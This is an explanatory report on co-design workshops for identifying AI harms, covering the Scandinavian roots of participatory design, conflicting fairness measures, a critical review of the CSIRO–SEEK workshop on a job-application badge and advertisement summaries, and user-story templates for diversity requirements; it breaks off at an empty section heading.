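# Co-design workshops for identifying AI harms: user stories, prioritisation boards and what becomes of the results

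## What is a co-design workshop on AI harms, and where does the method come from?

A co-design workshop on AI harms is a facilitated session in which people outside the research or design team help work out what an AI system could do wrong, to whom, and what its makers should do about it. The participants may be engineers and managers who run the system, customers who use it, or people it makes decisions about. They write down their concerns on paper or an online whiteboard, rank them, and address recommendations to a project leader who has authority over what the team builds next. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest published account. It describes a session that the Australian research agency CSIRO ran with the job site SEEK.

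*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses "co-design" to mean designers and stakeholders working together creatively throughout a design process, so a single workshop is at most one part of it. A stakeholder here is anyone who builds, runs or uses the system, or whom it affects. An affected person is anyone the system makes decisions about, or for whom its outputs have consequences, whether or not they ever use it. For example, a job applicant may never see the recruiter's software that ranks their résumé. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes such people's relationship to the system as "murky and indirect", and includes communities subject to welfare algorithms among them.

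Several older methods also collect opinions or evidence about a system. An interviewer hears one person at a time and later combines the answers alone. Focus group participants respond to one another, but the moderator brings the questions and takes the transcript away, and the group is not expected to produce a ranked list or a proposal. A survey can reach thousands of people and produce percentages, but only about the harms its designers thought to list. A technical bias test needs no participants. Engineers run the system on data and compare its outputs or errors across groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which law or policy forbids discrimination. The test can reveal gaps that people discussing the system would not have noticed, but only for the groups and outcomes that someone chose to measure.

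Workshops are popular, but it is not certain that they do better than these alternatives. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* that researchers often described their approach as "participatory design workshops" with little discussion of the tactics they used. They left open whether the workshops had achieved more than interviews and focus groups would have. The usual argument for workshops is that they involve people early. In *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the National Academies' proceedings of a series of expert meetings, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan observes that bringing in community members early makes a team much more likely to anticipate harms and address them before it builds or releases anything. Her observation is plausible and comes from an experienced researcher, but it is not a measured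 comparison.

### What counts as a harm

In this report, a harm is a bad effect of an AI system on a person or group. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) describe harms as "adverse lived experiences" resulting from a system's operation in the world. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five families. Workshop participants raise some kinds of harm far more readily than others, so it helps to have an example of each main kind in mind.

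Lost opportunity is the most familiar of these harms. Software that matches employers with candidates may rank men's résumés above those of other applicants, so a woman further down the list misses interviews without knowing it. Another harm is demeaning portrayal. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that web searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Such an advertisement is harmful because it suggests criminality, even if no one loses a job over it. Worse service occurs when a system performs poorly for some groups. Shelby and colleagues name speech recognition among the technologies prone to it. For example, a caller with an unfamiliar accent might have to repeat an address three times to an automated phone line. *The Generative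 AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists that extra effort as a harm in its own right, called "increased labor", even if the caller gets through in the end.

The remaining two families cover damage to relations between people and damage to society at large, such as deepening inequality. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, adopts all five categories and argues that the broad phrase "algorithmic bias" can obscure who is harmed most. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they drew mainly on academic literature, which leaves out much of what community advocates have documented. They also warn that any fixed list of harms can limit what its users imagine, which is a reason to ask people who have never read the list.

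### Why calculation cannot settle fairness

A fairness measure is a number, calculated from a system's decisions, that compares how different groups fare. There are many such measures, and the same shortlist can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another, so a team can't replace the discussion with a calculation.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the As and 20 of the Bs are qualified. The employer has time for 40 interviews. The screening software could pick half of the qualified people in each group (the proportional shortlist) or 20 qualified people from each group (the even shortlist).

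| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 20 |
| **Proportional shortlist:** people chosen | 30 | 10 |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 30% | 10% |
| Selection rate, qualified applicants | 50% | 50% |
| **Even shortlist:** people chosen | 20 | 20 |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate, qualified applicants | 33% | 100% |

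The proportional shortlist fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates for both groups, because an A is three times as likely as a B to get an interview. It meets equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among the qualified. The even shortlist meets demographic parity but fails equal opportunity. Everyone on either list is qualified, so the employer cannot use the quality of the candidates to choose between the lists.

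The conflict comes from the arithmetic, so better software cannot remove it. When a system picks only qualified people, a group's overall selection rate equals the share of the group that is qualified multiplied by the selection rate among its qualified members: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for group A, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for group B. If the qualified shares differ, both rates can be equal across the groups only when the system picks nobody. The employer could equalise both rates by also interviewing unqualified people: 18 qualified and 2 unqualified As, and 6 qualified and 14 unqualified Bs. Each group would then have a selection rate of 20 per cent overall and 30 per cent among the qualified. But 16 of the 40 interviews would go to people who cannot do the job, while 56 people who can would miss out.

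So somebody has to choose between the measures, and the choice depends on considerations outside the table. A defender of equal opportunity will argue that a qualified person's chances should not depend on group membership. A defender of demographic parity may ask where the figure of 20 came from. If "qualified" means "resembles people whom managers rated highly in the past", and those managers undervalued Bs, a system can fully satisfy equal opportunity and still perpetuate the old prejudice. If the figure reflects unequal schooling, somebody must also decide how much of that inequality an employer should compensate for. These are moral and sometimes legal judgements. Some complaints about fairness are not captured by either measure. For example, an applicant may object that nobody would explain a rejection, and this concern about procedure would remain even if both selection rates were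 equal.

Gathering people's values does not solve the problem either. Stimson and Raper (2024), in *Participatory AI*, imagine designers consulting the residents of a care home about a service robot, and ask what the designers should do when the residents' values conflict. Any workshop faces the same difficulty, but it can present the choice to people who would otherwise never have known that anyone was making it.

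### From the shop floor to the whiteboard

Participatory design, the practice of giving people a say in the technology that affects them, began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. *Participatory design that matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) describes it as a tool for workers and their unions to influence the changes that came when management brought in computers. The Swedish researcher Pelle Ehn, who took part in several of the early projects, recounts them in *Scandinavian Design*.

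In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research. Under the original, conventional plan, two researchers and two union officials would study computer-based planning systems, with local branches at four workplaces as reference groups. This failed because union members could not apply the findings to their daily work. The project then reversed the roles, so that local branches chose the problems, formed investigation groups that met for two or three hours at least twice a week, and called on the researchers for help. One result was a series of "data agreements", including a national one in 1975, which required employers to inform workers about new computer systems in language a non-specialist could follow, before putting decisions into effect.

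DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, is a more troubling precedent. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, management was introducing a planning system that broke repair jobs into steps as small as removing a single pin. Each of management's project groups included at least one union representative, but Ehn judges the union's chances of influencing the design this way to have been "more or less illusory", because the basic question of how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda. The union got further with a separate 14-member investigation, which concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use. Management officially accepted this position, and repair workers drew up their own plan, in which teams would rotate tasks and organise their own work. The workers had technical advice from the researchers, the backing of a national union and,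 from 1977, a law that required employers to negotiate before major changes but still let them make the final decision.

The UTOPIA project followed in 1981 according to Ehn, or in 1980 according to the German design foundation Bauhaus Dessau. Researchers and graphic workers tried to design new tools for newspaper page make-up. Diagrams of data flows did not help, but communication improved drastically once the designers built mock-ups on which the printers could lay out pages and show what their craft involved. Cards, maps and prototypes serve much the same purpose in workshops today.

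Co-design workshops on AI harms also draw on the future workshop. *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a worksheet from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, credits this method to Robert Jungk, Rüdiger Lutz and Norbert Müllert in the 1980s. Participants criticise the present, imagine a desirable future, and then plan how to get there. The method was meant for all citizens, so it extended participation beyond the workplace. Sessions on AI harms still follow its order, with complaints before remedies.

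In the 2000s "co-design" became a common name for work of this kind, and by 2008 the academic journal *CoDesign* was in its fourth volume. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues note that co-design typically lacks the explicit politics of participatory design and concentrates on particular products, whereas the older tradition was also concerned with the institutions around them. In that older tradition, Ehn and his colleagues rejected what they called the harmony view of organisations, the idea that conflict is a misunderstanding that good analysis will clear up, and deliberately took the workers' side. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) traces today's workshops and role-playing exercises to the same Scandinavian origins, but describes their aim as building consensus among diverse stakeholders.

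The workshops took their written materials from software engineering. In the older "waterfall" sequence, a team fixes the requirements, then designs, codes and tests, whereas an agile team returns to each of these stages repeatedly. Agile teams record what people need in user stories, which are one-sentence requirements written from the point of view of someone in a particular role. Bano and colleagues explain that the stories shift attention from writing about requirements to talking about them. User stories are also practical because a concern phrased this way already resembles an entry in the developers' backlog, the ordered list from which a software team takes its next tasks.

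Participation in AI mostly dates from 2018 onward. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, collected records of 131 participatory AI projects and found that 124 had begun in 2018 or later, 96 of them in 2021 or later. Mushkani cautions that the collection is not a census. It relies on public documents, found mainly through searches in English and German, and four countries account for 71 of the projects. In this collection, people took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training a model in only 16. A harms workshop fits this pattern, since outsiders discuss what a system is for and how to supervise it but leave the model to the engineers.

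### The four steps of a session

Formats vary a good deal, but workshops often follow the same sequence. Someone frames the system, participants raise concerns, the group ranks them, and recommendations go to the people in charge.

Framing means explaining the system well enough for a non-specialist to criticise it. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers ran three-hour workshops about a system listed in a public register of government algorithms. They opened with a 20-minute presentation that worked through a safety analysis of a different system, one that assesses welfare eligibility, and then gave participants a draft map of the system under study. A prepared map saves time, but it also steers participants towards the parts the researchers have already drawn.

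Participants in that study raised concerns by annotating the maps and filling in worksheets, while those at SEEK wrote user stories. Ranking can be very simple. In the hiring study *Diversity is Having the Diversity* (2024), groups of six and seven people tried prototype tools on an online whiteboard, then each person put a star beside a favourite. The stars were votes on designs, but a group can rank harms the same way.

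Who receives the results depends on who organised the workshop. The annotated maps of the government system went to the researchers, who later used them in a safety analysis. In the SEEK workshop, which Bano and colleagues describe as including all four steps, the participants addressed their recommendations to the company's project leaders.

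## How does a workshop run, and what did one at a job site produce?

SEEK runs online job marketplaces in Australia, New Zealand, South East Asia and Hong Kong. In its sustainability report for the year to June 2024, SEEK (2024) put its reach at about 40 million candidates and 400,000 employers, so a small fault in one feature can affect many people who don't know how it works. CSIRO's researchers had guidelines on diversity and inclusion in AI, and they came to SEEK to find out whether people who build AI products could use them. The study by Bano and colleagues has three authors from Data61, a research group within CSIRO, and two from SEEK, so the organisers and the host evaluated their own event.

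### The guidelines and their five pillars

Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) set out the guidelines for technologists, data scientists and project leaders in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*. Zowghi also co-wrote the SEEK study. They define diversity as the representation of people's differing attributes, such as race, sex, age and disability, in a group or society. They define inclusion as actively involving and representing the people most relevant to a system, both those it affects and those who influence it. They drew the advice from research literature, official reports and conversations with specialists, and do not claim it is complete.

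They sort the advice into five "pillars". The humans pillar covers both the people who build a system and the people it affects, and includes advice to give users an accessible way to report harm. The data pillar covers what a team collects, from whom, and how it labels and stores the material. For example, training data should reflect the make-up of the communities that the system will affect. The process pillar covers the work from the first idea through development to monitoring after release. The system pillar covers the product in the setting where people use it, so teams should bring new groups of users into successive rounds of testing. The governance pillar covers the policies, risk controls and lines of responsibility around the product, whether in one team, a company or a whole industry.

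The pillars overlap. Advice to record how a team found and responded to bias appears almost word for word under both process and system. Many of the guidelines are also very general. One is that teams should codify "diverse values and cultural perspectives" in their mathematical models. A developer could agree with this and still not know what to change in the summary of a job advertisement. Bano and colleagues meant to use the workshop to work out, with the people responsible for particular features, what the guidelines would require of each one.

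The workshop had particular difficulty with two of the guidelines. Zowghi and da Rimini warn that diverse members of a design team "should not be expected to stand in for impacted cohorts", because people within those groups differ. They also advise teams to collect demographic data from users, including age and gender identity, to monitor a system for bias.

### Choosing the features and writing the first stories

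The researchers first met SEEK's head of responsible AI to identify features to which the guidelines might apply. They chose a badge that encourages job seekers to apply for a role and a tool that summarises job advertisements. Neither feature directly marks down applicants, unlike Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which Bano and colleagues cite as an example of biased hiring software. Amazon's tool learned to mark down women's résumés from ten years of mostly male ones.

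The "Strong Applicant Badge" shows job seekers that they may be a good match for an advertised role. The software compares the advertisement with the skills and work experience in a person's résumé or SEEK profile, and SEEK hopes the badge will give people the confidence to apply. A staff member explains on SEEK's job-seeker forum, *Join New Zealand's career community*, that employers do not see the badge. Any harm from the badge itself therefore comes from its effect on whether people apply. For example, if the software fails to recognise a foreign qualification, a well-qualified migrant may see no badge, conclude that they are unsuitable, and not apply, and the employer would not know about them.

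The summarisation tool saves recruiters time by writing short versions of job advertisements. The summary's wording and tone can influence who feels welcome to apply, and leaving out details is also a risk. If an advertisement mentions flexible hours in its last paragraph and the summary omits them, someone skimming twenty summaries will not know to open it.

For each feature, the researchers then wrote user stories and matched them to numbered guidelines. They publish twelve examples, six for each feature. In one, an older job seeker wants the system's data to include people of different ages. In another, a non-native English speaker wants summaries without jargon. The twelve stories fall under five guidelines, all from the humans, data and process pillars.

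Some of the matches between stories and guidelines are loose. A story about a job seeker who prefers employers with a good record on gender diversity is matched with a guideline that Zowghi and da Rimini wrote mainly about labels for images of faces. A request for gender-neutral language is matched with advice about realistic testing. The matching was supposed to fit general guidance to a particular product, but such loosely related guidelines add little to the stories. Several of the badge stories also describe a different kind of software. In one, a woman in a male-dominated field wants to be judged solely on her qualifications, but the badge does not judge applicants for employers. People who worked on the product could notice such mismatches more easily than a visiting researcher, which is one argument for including them in the workshop.

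AI's part in the preparation is less clear. In their introduction, Bano and colleagues mention AI-generated personas, which are invented people whose point of view the participants take. They also list using generative AI to illustrate possible impacts among the study's lessons. In their account of the method, however, they cover only user stories and "diverse roles", and do not identify the software that produced the personas or explain how anyone checked them.

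### The session at head office

The workshop took place at SEEK's head office in Melbourne. The participants were product owners (who decide what a product team should work on), data scientists and specialists in AI governance. All were SEEK employees, and each had worked on at least one of the two features. Nobody took part as a job seeker or an outside employer.

By the researchers' own standards, this was a serious gap. Bano and colleagues write that such workshops need human-resources professionals, ethicists, legal experts and underrepresented groups, and the guideline about team members standing in for affected people applies directly to this session. The researchers do not explain why they limited attendance to staff. Possible reasons are that employees can discuss an unreleased model or a known weakness without a confidentiality agreement, and that they know which data the company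 holds. But they could only guess how a refugee with an overseas degree reads a page of job advertisements, unless they had been in that position themselves.

Work on each feature began with a detailed presentation of the models, the workflow and the ethical problems that might arise. Participants then wrote their own stories on a template, using the researchers' stories as a starting point. They took on roles that differed in gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics, and posted their stories on Miro, an online whiteboard. Everyone could then vote for the stories that SEEK should deal with first. The study reproduces only the part of the board that covers summaries, where the top story received six votes. In it, an employer wants an accurate summary that will encourage a diverse range of candidates to click on the advertisement.

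The prepared stories probably steered participants without limiting them to the same concerns. One participant, writing as a candidate from a racial minority, wanted "a straightforward way" to ask for context and report suspicious advertisements. The researchers had already supplied a story in which an ethnic minority professional wants "a straightforward mechanism" for reporting insensitive language. Other contributions have no counterpart among the published examples, including those about a mother who needs to know whether a job fits around school hours, a person who requires visa sponsorship, and someone with undiagnosed ADHD who wonders whether the employer would make adjustments. Still, a group that started with a blank board might have raised entirely different concerns.

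Bano and colleagues summarise the board's main themes as accessibility, personalisation and the reduction of human bias. They also write that "job seekers expressed the need" for summaries tailored to them, but SEEK employees wrote those stories while imagining themselves as job seekers. Some may have drawn on their own disability or experience of migration, but the study has no information about this. A reader who saw only the results could easily conclude that SEEK had consulted disabled people and migrants.

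After working on each feature, participants compared their concerns with the guidelines and drew up recommendations for project leaders. The table pairs concerns and recommendations by subject, though the study lists them separately.

| Feature | Concern | Recommendation on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | Training data may not represent minority groups | None |
| Badge | Without protected attributes, SEEK cannot measure fairness properly | Monitor who sees the badge by more than gender, including First Nations candidates |
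| Badge | Staff and users may not know what drives the model | None |
| Badge | Seeing or not seeing the badge may affect the decision to apply | Survey stakeholders about how minority groups perceive applications and how confident they feel |
| Summaries | False alarms about bias create manual work | None |
| Summaries | Language models handle gendered languages badly | Put stronger diversity and inclusion considerations into the prompts |
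| Summaries | Human-written summaries serve as the standard of quality | Train on synthetic examples, both good and bad |

### The badge: measuring fairness without the data

The participants' main difficulty with the badge was a lack of data. To check whether the badge reaches different groups equally, SEEK needs to know who belongs to each group, but collecting protected attributes during hiring is legally sensitive. A company can ask job seekers for this information as part of a specific research project. Participants pointed out that such samples are small and that self-reporting introduces bias, since people who choose to answer may differ from those who do not.

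A small sample can make the exercise almost useless. Suppose 35 per cent of all job seekers see the badge on a certain type of vacancy. A survey reaches 40 people from a minority group, and 10 of them (25 per cent) saw it. With so few respondents, the true rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere between about 14 and 40 per cent, so the company would not know whether there was a large gap or none.

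One alternative is to infer people's attributes, for example by guessing ethnicity from a name. Participants discussed the ethics and limits of this approach. Such guesses are often wrong, and they attach a sensitive label to people without their consent. Zowghi and da Rimini's advice to collect demographic data from users is therefore harder to follow in recruitment than it looks. They acknowledge elsewhere in the guidelines that some people will not feel comfortable disclosing attributes such as sexuality or religion. An objection from the staff who would have to carry out the advice is still useful, and it is the kind of result that tailoring guidelines should produce.

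Participants also wanted the company to be more open, internally and with users, about what influences the model's results. They were concerned about latent variables, which are unnamed patterns in the data that affect a result. For instance, a model could treat a long career break as a sign of poor fit and so disadvantage many mothers, even if it had no data on anyone's sex.

Bano and colleagues report that the badge's possible psychological effect was discussed only briefly. This is surprising, because the feature's whole purpose is to influence the decision to apply. An undeserved badge can do harm as well as a missing one, but the reported concerns do not include false encouragement. The SEEK staff member who replied to a job seeker on the New Zealand forum conceded that a disappointment "could hit a little harder" after the badge had appeared.

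The recommendation to monitor the badge "beyond gender" implies that SEEK was already comparing men and women. Extending the comparison to First Nations candidates requires data that participants had described as hard to obtain, and the study does not propose a way of obtaining it. SEEK would also have to choose between the fairness measures illustrated by the earlier shortlist example. Comparing how often each group sees the badge tests demographic parity. To test equal opportunity, SEEK would have to compare only the people who really are strong applicants, and identify them without relying on the model under test. Bano and colleagues mention that the tension between merit and diversity came up in connection with the badge, but they do not record how participants thought SEEK should resolve it.

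The proposed survey is more practical, and it is the closest the workshop came to questioning affected people. SEEK had some experience of doing this by other means. SEEK says that in the year to June 2024 it worked with Aboriginal strategy and research advisers to understand what prevents Indigenous Australians from finding meaningful and lasting work, and used their recommendations in its First Nations strategy. It is not known whether anyone connected that research with the badge.

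### The summaries: when people set the standard

For the summaries, participants first considered workload. SEEK might use an automatic filter to flag advertisements for possible bias, and a person would have to check or rewrite each flagged summary. A filter with many false alarms would waste a lot of time. In the year to June 2024, SEEK automatically scanned 4.9 million job advertisements for a different check, part of its fair-hiring controls, and escalated about 487,000 for manual review. If a bias filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 4.9 million summaries, reviewers would have another 49,000 to read.

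Employees would raise this concern, though job seekers probably would not. It is still somewhat relevant to harm, because reviewers who must clear thousands of false alarms are more likely to miss a summary that actually discourages people from applying.

Participants also observed that language models work less well in languages in which nouns have a gender. In these languages the ordinary word for an occupation may be masculine or feminine, so a neutral summary takes more than changing a pronoun. Their example was French, although SEEK's marketplaces are in Australia, New Zealand and Asia. Bano and colleagues do not discuss the languages in which most of SEEK's Asian users search for work.

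The most interesting concern was that SEEK judged the tool by how closely its summaries resembled those written by people. If the human writers habitually described a sales job as suitable for someone "young and hungry", a model would score higher for copying the phrase than for dropping it. A model would also score lower for mentioning wheelchair access if the writers usually left it out. The tool's scores could therefore improve while it reproduced the habits that the company wanted to change.

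Participants recommended better prompts (the written instructions given to a language model) and synthetic training data (examples created for the purpose rather than collected). A set of good and bad summaries could teach the model which habits to avoid, but somebody has to decide which summaries are good, and that judgement can carry the same biases. The recommendations, as the study gives them, do not include changing the standard used to score the tool. If SEEK kept scoring it against the old human summaries, a more inclusive prompt might make its results look worse.

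The vote's effect on the recommendations is also unclear. Many stories on the board were about specific information, such as whether an employer sponsors visas or a job's physical demands. The recommendations for the summaries do not mention any of this information, and Bano and colleagues do not explain how the group got from the stories to the recommendations.

### Interviews after six months

About six months after the workshop, eight participants agreed to interviews by video call. The interviewers asked about awareness, the ability to put the principles into practice, changes in the interviewee's team, and effects on the company. For each theme, they asked the interviewee to answer true or false to a statement they read out, and then asked an open question.

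Six of the eight interviewees said that their awareness of diversity and inclusion in AI had increased. They mostly credited the time set aside to think and the guided discussion. One valued the view of facilitators from outside the company. Another reported that their team had since widened its idea of fairness when evaluating its services, which is the most concrete change in the study. However, memories were already fading, and one interviewee remembered an "aha" moment but not what the insight had been.

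Only three thought they had become better at acting on the principles. One described a team that now framed questions to users in ways it would not have considered before. Others did not know how to enforce what the group had discussed, or said that functional requirements came first. Interviewees again mentioned the lack of demographic data, along with a shortage of time and the difficulty of defending work that brings in no revenue. One team had identified possible concerns but could not decide which to investigate.

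Seven said they would endorse a clear, guided process for applying the guidelines at SEEK. One suggested training the responsible-AI "champion" in each team to start regular reviews. But some of their colleagues regarded the existing responsible-AI training as a burden, and one interviewee expected people to resist a formal process because it would take time. Bano and colleagues speculate that teams will not change their habits until management tells them to.

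None of the eight participants could recall seeing the workshop's notes and recommendations afterwards. Either the organisers did not circulate them or they made no impression, and the study does not establish which. Either way, the participants returned to work without a document they could consult or hold anyone to. This would have taken little effort to prevent, and it alone could explain much of why six felt more aware but only three felt more able to act.

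The published figures do not quite match the questions. One of the true-or-false statements was that the workshop had "contributed to real-world improvements" in diversity and inclusion at SEEK. Under this theme, Bano and colleagues report the weaker claim that five of the eight thought it had contributed positively to discussions. Several interviewees could not name any action that had followed. Another statement was about changes in the team's approach. Bano and colleagues give no count for this and report only that changes were limited. They report instead that seven would endorse a guided process, although the published list contains no question about that.

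The researchers also asked SEEK's responsible-AI leadership for its view. The leaders thought that workshops alone could not change a company's culture, and that the principles had to become part of ordinary business processes. They considered it impractical to apply every guideline to every feature, and preferred to quickly identify the few uses of AI where the stakes for diversity and inclusion were highest. They proposed keeping a database of user stories for later discussions and holding regular co-design workshops, with outside experts to bring in fresh views. They also wanted diversity and inclusion added to SEEK's impact assessments, the documented reviews of whom an AI system may help or harm. The study does not name these leaders or make clear whether they include either of its two SEEK authors.

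### How far to trust the results

The study has no comparison group and no measurement from before the workshop, so it cannot isolate the workshop's effect. Other initiatives at SEEK could also have raised awareness. In the year to June 2024, the company published an internal guide to generative AI, with online and in-person training, and carried out responsible-AI reviews of 96 per cent of its high-priority AI services. The study dates from November 2024 and the interviews took place about six months after the workshop, so the workshop was held no later than about May 2024. It may well have overlapped with the training, and employees looking back would find it hard to separate the effects of the two.

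The positive answers also rest entirely on self-report. Bano and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to please, and that familiarity with their own products may have influenced what they said in the workshop. They hoped that outside facilitators and open questions would encourage people to be frank, but some of the wording was leading. The follow-up to the statement about awareness was "In what ways has your awareness increased?", which presupposes an increase.

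These biases make the disappointing answers more believable than the encouraging ones. Employees who wanted to be polite to the researchers, or to present their company well, had no reason to deny getting better at applying the guidelines, yet five of the eight did not report an improvement. Two of the authors work for SEEK and still published findings that are unflattering to the company. The figure of six for awareness is best treated as an upper estimate among the people interviewed, while the missing notes and the small number of concrete changes are probably real.

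The study does not report how many people attended, when the session took place or how long it lasted. Without the attendance figure, nobody can calculate a response rate. The eight people who consented to interviews would be most of a group of ten, but in a group of thirty they may have been the most enthusiastic. The study also omits the board for the badge, the number of votes each person had and how participants came by their roles. Another team could copy the general format from the published account, but could not repeat the workshop closely enough to test the findings.

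*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports such details for a company workshop held in November 2025 on requirements under the European Union's AI Act. Eight people attended for 90 minutes: three AI engineers, four full-stack developers and a product owner. They completed surveys before and after the session, and an outside co-facilitator kept independent notes. A before-and-after survey cannot rule out other influences either, but it does not depend on people remembering half a year later how much they used to know.

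Bano and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to other companies. SEEK already had a responsible-AI framework, staff to run it and training for employees. A firm without these might learn more from a first workshop, because its staff would know less at the start, or it might do even less with the results.

### What CSIRO and SEEK did next

The two organisations remained in contact, and SEEK's *SEK 2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) and undated web page *Responsible AI* both name CSIRO's diversity and inclusion team as a partner. The following year SEEK (2026) announced certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a new executive forum to oversee responsible AI. Both steps fit the leadership's wish to build such work into the company's processes, but SEEK does not link either to the workshop. In its annual accounts of responsible AI for 2025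 and 2026, SEEK reports that it reviewed 94 per cent of high-priority AI services each year, but does not mention the badge or how often different groups see it.

CSIRO's *D&I in AI*, a web page about its work with industry, lists the SEEK workshop as complete, a second workshop with the Australian broadcaster ABC as coming soon, and a collaboration with a large insurer as under way. It includes no results from the ABC or the insurer, so SEEK is the only one of the three with an outcome that outsiders can examine. The ABC workshop was to cover the creation and distribution of media content, where the likely harms include stereotyped portrayals as well as lost opportunities, so it would have been a good test of whether the format works outside recruitment.

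The same group has since concentrated on written tools. CSIRO's *Inclusive AI Toolkit*, still in development according to its web page, is meant to adapt the guidelines to healthcare, education and government services. CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026) accompanies a set of 253 questions arranged under the same five pillars, with 92 about process and 23 about the system. A team can work through such questions without hiring a facilitator or holding a workshop, but it then loses the discussion that SEEK's employees credited with most of what they had learned. For an earlier paper on the same set, *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025), the researchers tried the questions on 70 AI-generated personas.

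## What can a user story say about a harm, and what does it leave out?

The participants at SEEK wrote their concerns on a template, and any template suits some concerns better than others. The usual template for a user story is "As a [role], I want [something] so that [reason]". On a job site, a story might read "As a recruiter, I want to sort applications by date so that I can answer the earliest ones first". In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) trace most current versions of the template to wording that a company called Connextra produced in 2001 and the author Mike Cohn later popularised.

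Software teams like the format because a story fits on an index card and shows a developer who wants a feature and why. If the recruiter's aim is to answer people in order, a developer may suggest an automatic reminder instead of a sorting button. The card is only the first step in what practitioners call card, conversation and confirmation. The team discusses the card with the customer, and they agree on acceptance criteria, which are tests of whether the finished feature does what the customer wanted. Cohn wanted customers or users to take part throughout, whereas older methods typically involved them only at the beginning and the end.

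Lucassen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Agile Requirements*, thought user stories were so often poor that they drew up 13 criteria for a good one. Dalpiaz and Sturm (2020), in *Conceptualizing Requirements using User Stories and Use Cases*, note that people often leave out the reason. This omission matters especially when a story is about a harm, because the harm usually appears in the "so that" clause. "I want larger text" sounds like a matter of taste until the writer adds "so that I can read the dosage".

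### A template for diversity requirements

In *AI for All*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2023) adapted the user story format to diversity and inclusion. They condensed the challenges and guidelines from their earlier literature reviews into 23 themes, such as accessibility and bias in data, and then proposed a template that identifies who is asking, what they want a process or artifact to do, and why. An artifact is the AI system or its data, and a process is the development, operation or governance of that system. The person asking can be a developer, a user, a policymaker, or anyone the system affects, even through its "mere existence".

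A user story must meet two conditions to count as a diversity requirement. First, it must mention a protected attribute, either in the role, as in "a non-binary user", or in the behaviour, as when a system gives spoken feedback so that people with impaired sight can use it. The group with that attribute need not be a minority, and which attributes count as protected depends on the law, company policy, social expectations or personal values. Second, the project owner must be responsible for and control the role, process or artifact.

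The table applies both rules to invented concerns about a face-recognition system that opens office doors and logs working hours. The project owner here is the company that makes the system.

| Concern | Protected attribute? | Within the owner's control? | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera often fails to recognise dark-skinned employees | Yes, race | Yes | Yes |
| Managers can use the log to monitor everyone's breaks | No | Yes | No |
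| The law gives women who veil no right to refuse a face scan | Yes, religion and sex | No | No |
| A cleaning agency docks migrant workers' pay when the log shows them as late | Yes, national origin | No | No |

The first rule keeps the list focused on diversity, as the researchers intended. But a workshop on harms in general that used the same rule would exclude the concern about monitoring just because monitoring harms everyone in the office equally.

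The second rule exists because a backlog full of things the team cannot do is useless. Bano and colleagues give the example of a small start-up, which cannot tell a national government what to do. In another example, developers receive anonymous feedback and cannot influence who sends it, so a story that calls for demographically representative feedback would be "worthy, but not actionable".

An excluded harm still happens, and the team often controls part of it. Developers who cannot balance their feedback can stop retraining the model on it. The door company cannot change the law, but it can put a card reader beside the camera. It does not control the agency's pay rules, but it can let workers correct a false entry in the log. So somebody who examines a concern that fails the second test may find a smaller one within it that passes.

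The answer also depends on whose project it is. The employer who buys the door system could insist that the agency stop docking pay, while the maker could not. When a harm arises between several organisations, each can truthfully say that most of it is outside its control. A workshop that uses this rule should therefore keep a second list of the concerns it excludes, addressed to whoever could act on them.

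### Four experts and GPT-4

Bano and colleagues tried out their template on the door system and on a voice assistant for medical staff, which transcribes spoken notes, comments on scans and test results, and guides people through procedures. Four experts in requirements, diversity and AI (three women and one man) wrote stories about each system. It is unclear from the study whether the experts were independent of Bano and colleagues.

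In their stories about the door, a woman wearing a niqab wanted the camera to recognise her by her eyes alone. A firefighter in heavy uniform did not want to lose time in an emergency, and a delivery worker with large boxes did not want to set off an alert. A smoker wanted the log to allow for breaks outside. The experts labelled several of these stories "occupation" or "lifestyle", so those stories satisfy the first rule only if "protected attribute" is interpreted broadly.

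In two other stories, a manager wanted reports on the team's movements during working hours, and a chief executive wanted figures on time spent off site. These reports could cause the problem that worried the smoker, yet on a board all three stories would look like the same kind of requirement. Bano and colleagues hold that inclusion means listing every point of view, and they recognise that requirements can conflict. But the user story format has no way to show whether a requirement would prevent a harm or cause it.

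After each session, the researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same themes, template and description, and asked for at least one story per theme. GPT-4's stories about the door mainly covered familiar attributes such as race, gender, religion, age and disability, while the participants' stories covered a wider range of situations. For the medical assistant, participants wrote about practical obstacles, including strong accents, a stammer, noisy wards and a two-year-old babbling in the background. GPT-4 wrote more about patients' cultures, religions and gender identities.

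Bano and colleagues concluded that people and the model complemented each other. They based this on their own reading of the two sets of stories, without independent judges, and the model dates from 2023. Producing enough stories is no longer a problem. *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) evaluated 1,260 stories that three newer models had written from research abstracts.

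### From workshop notes to stories

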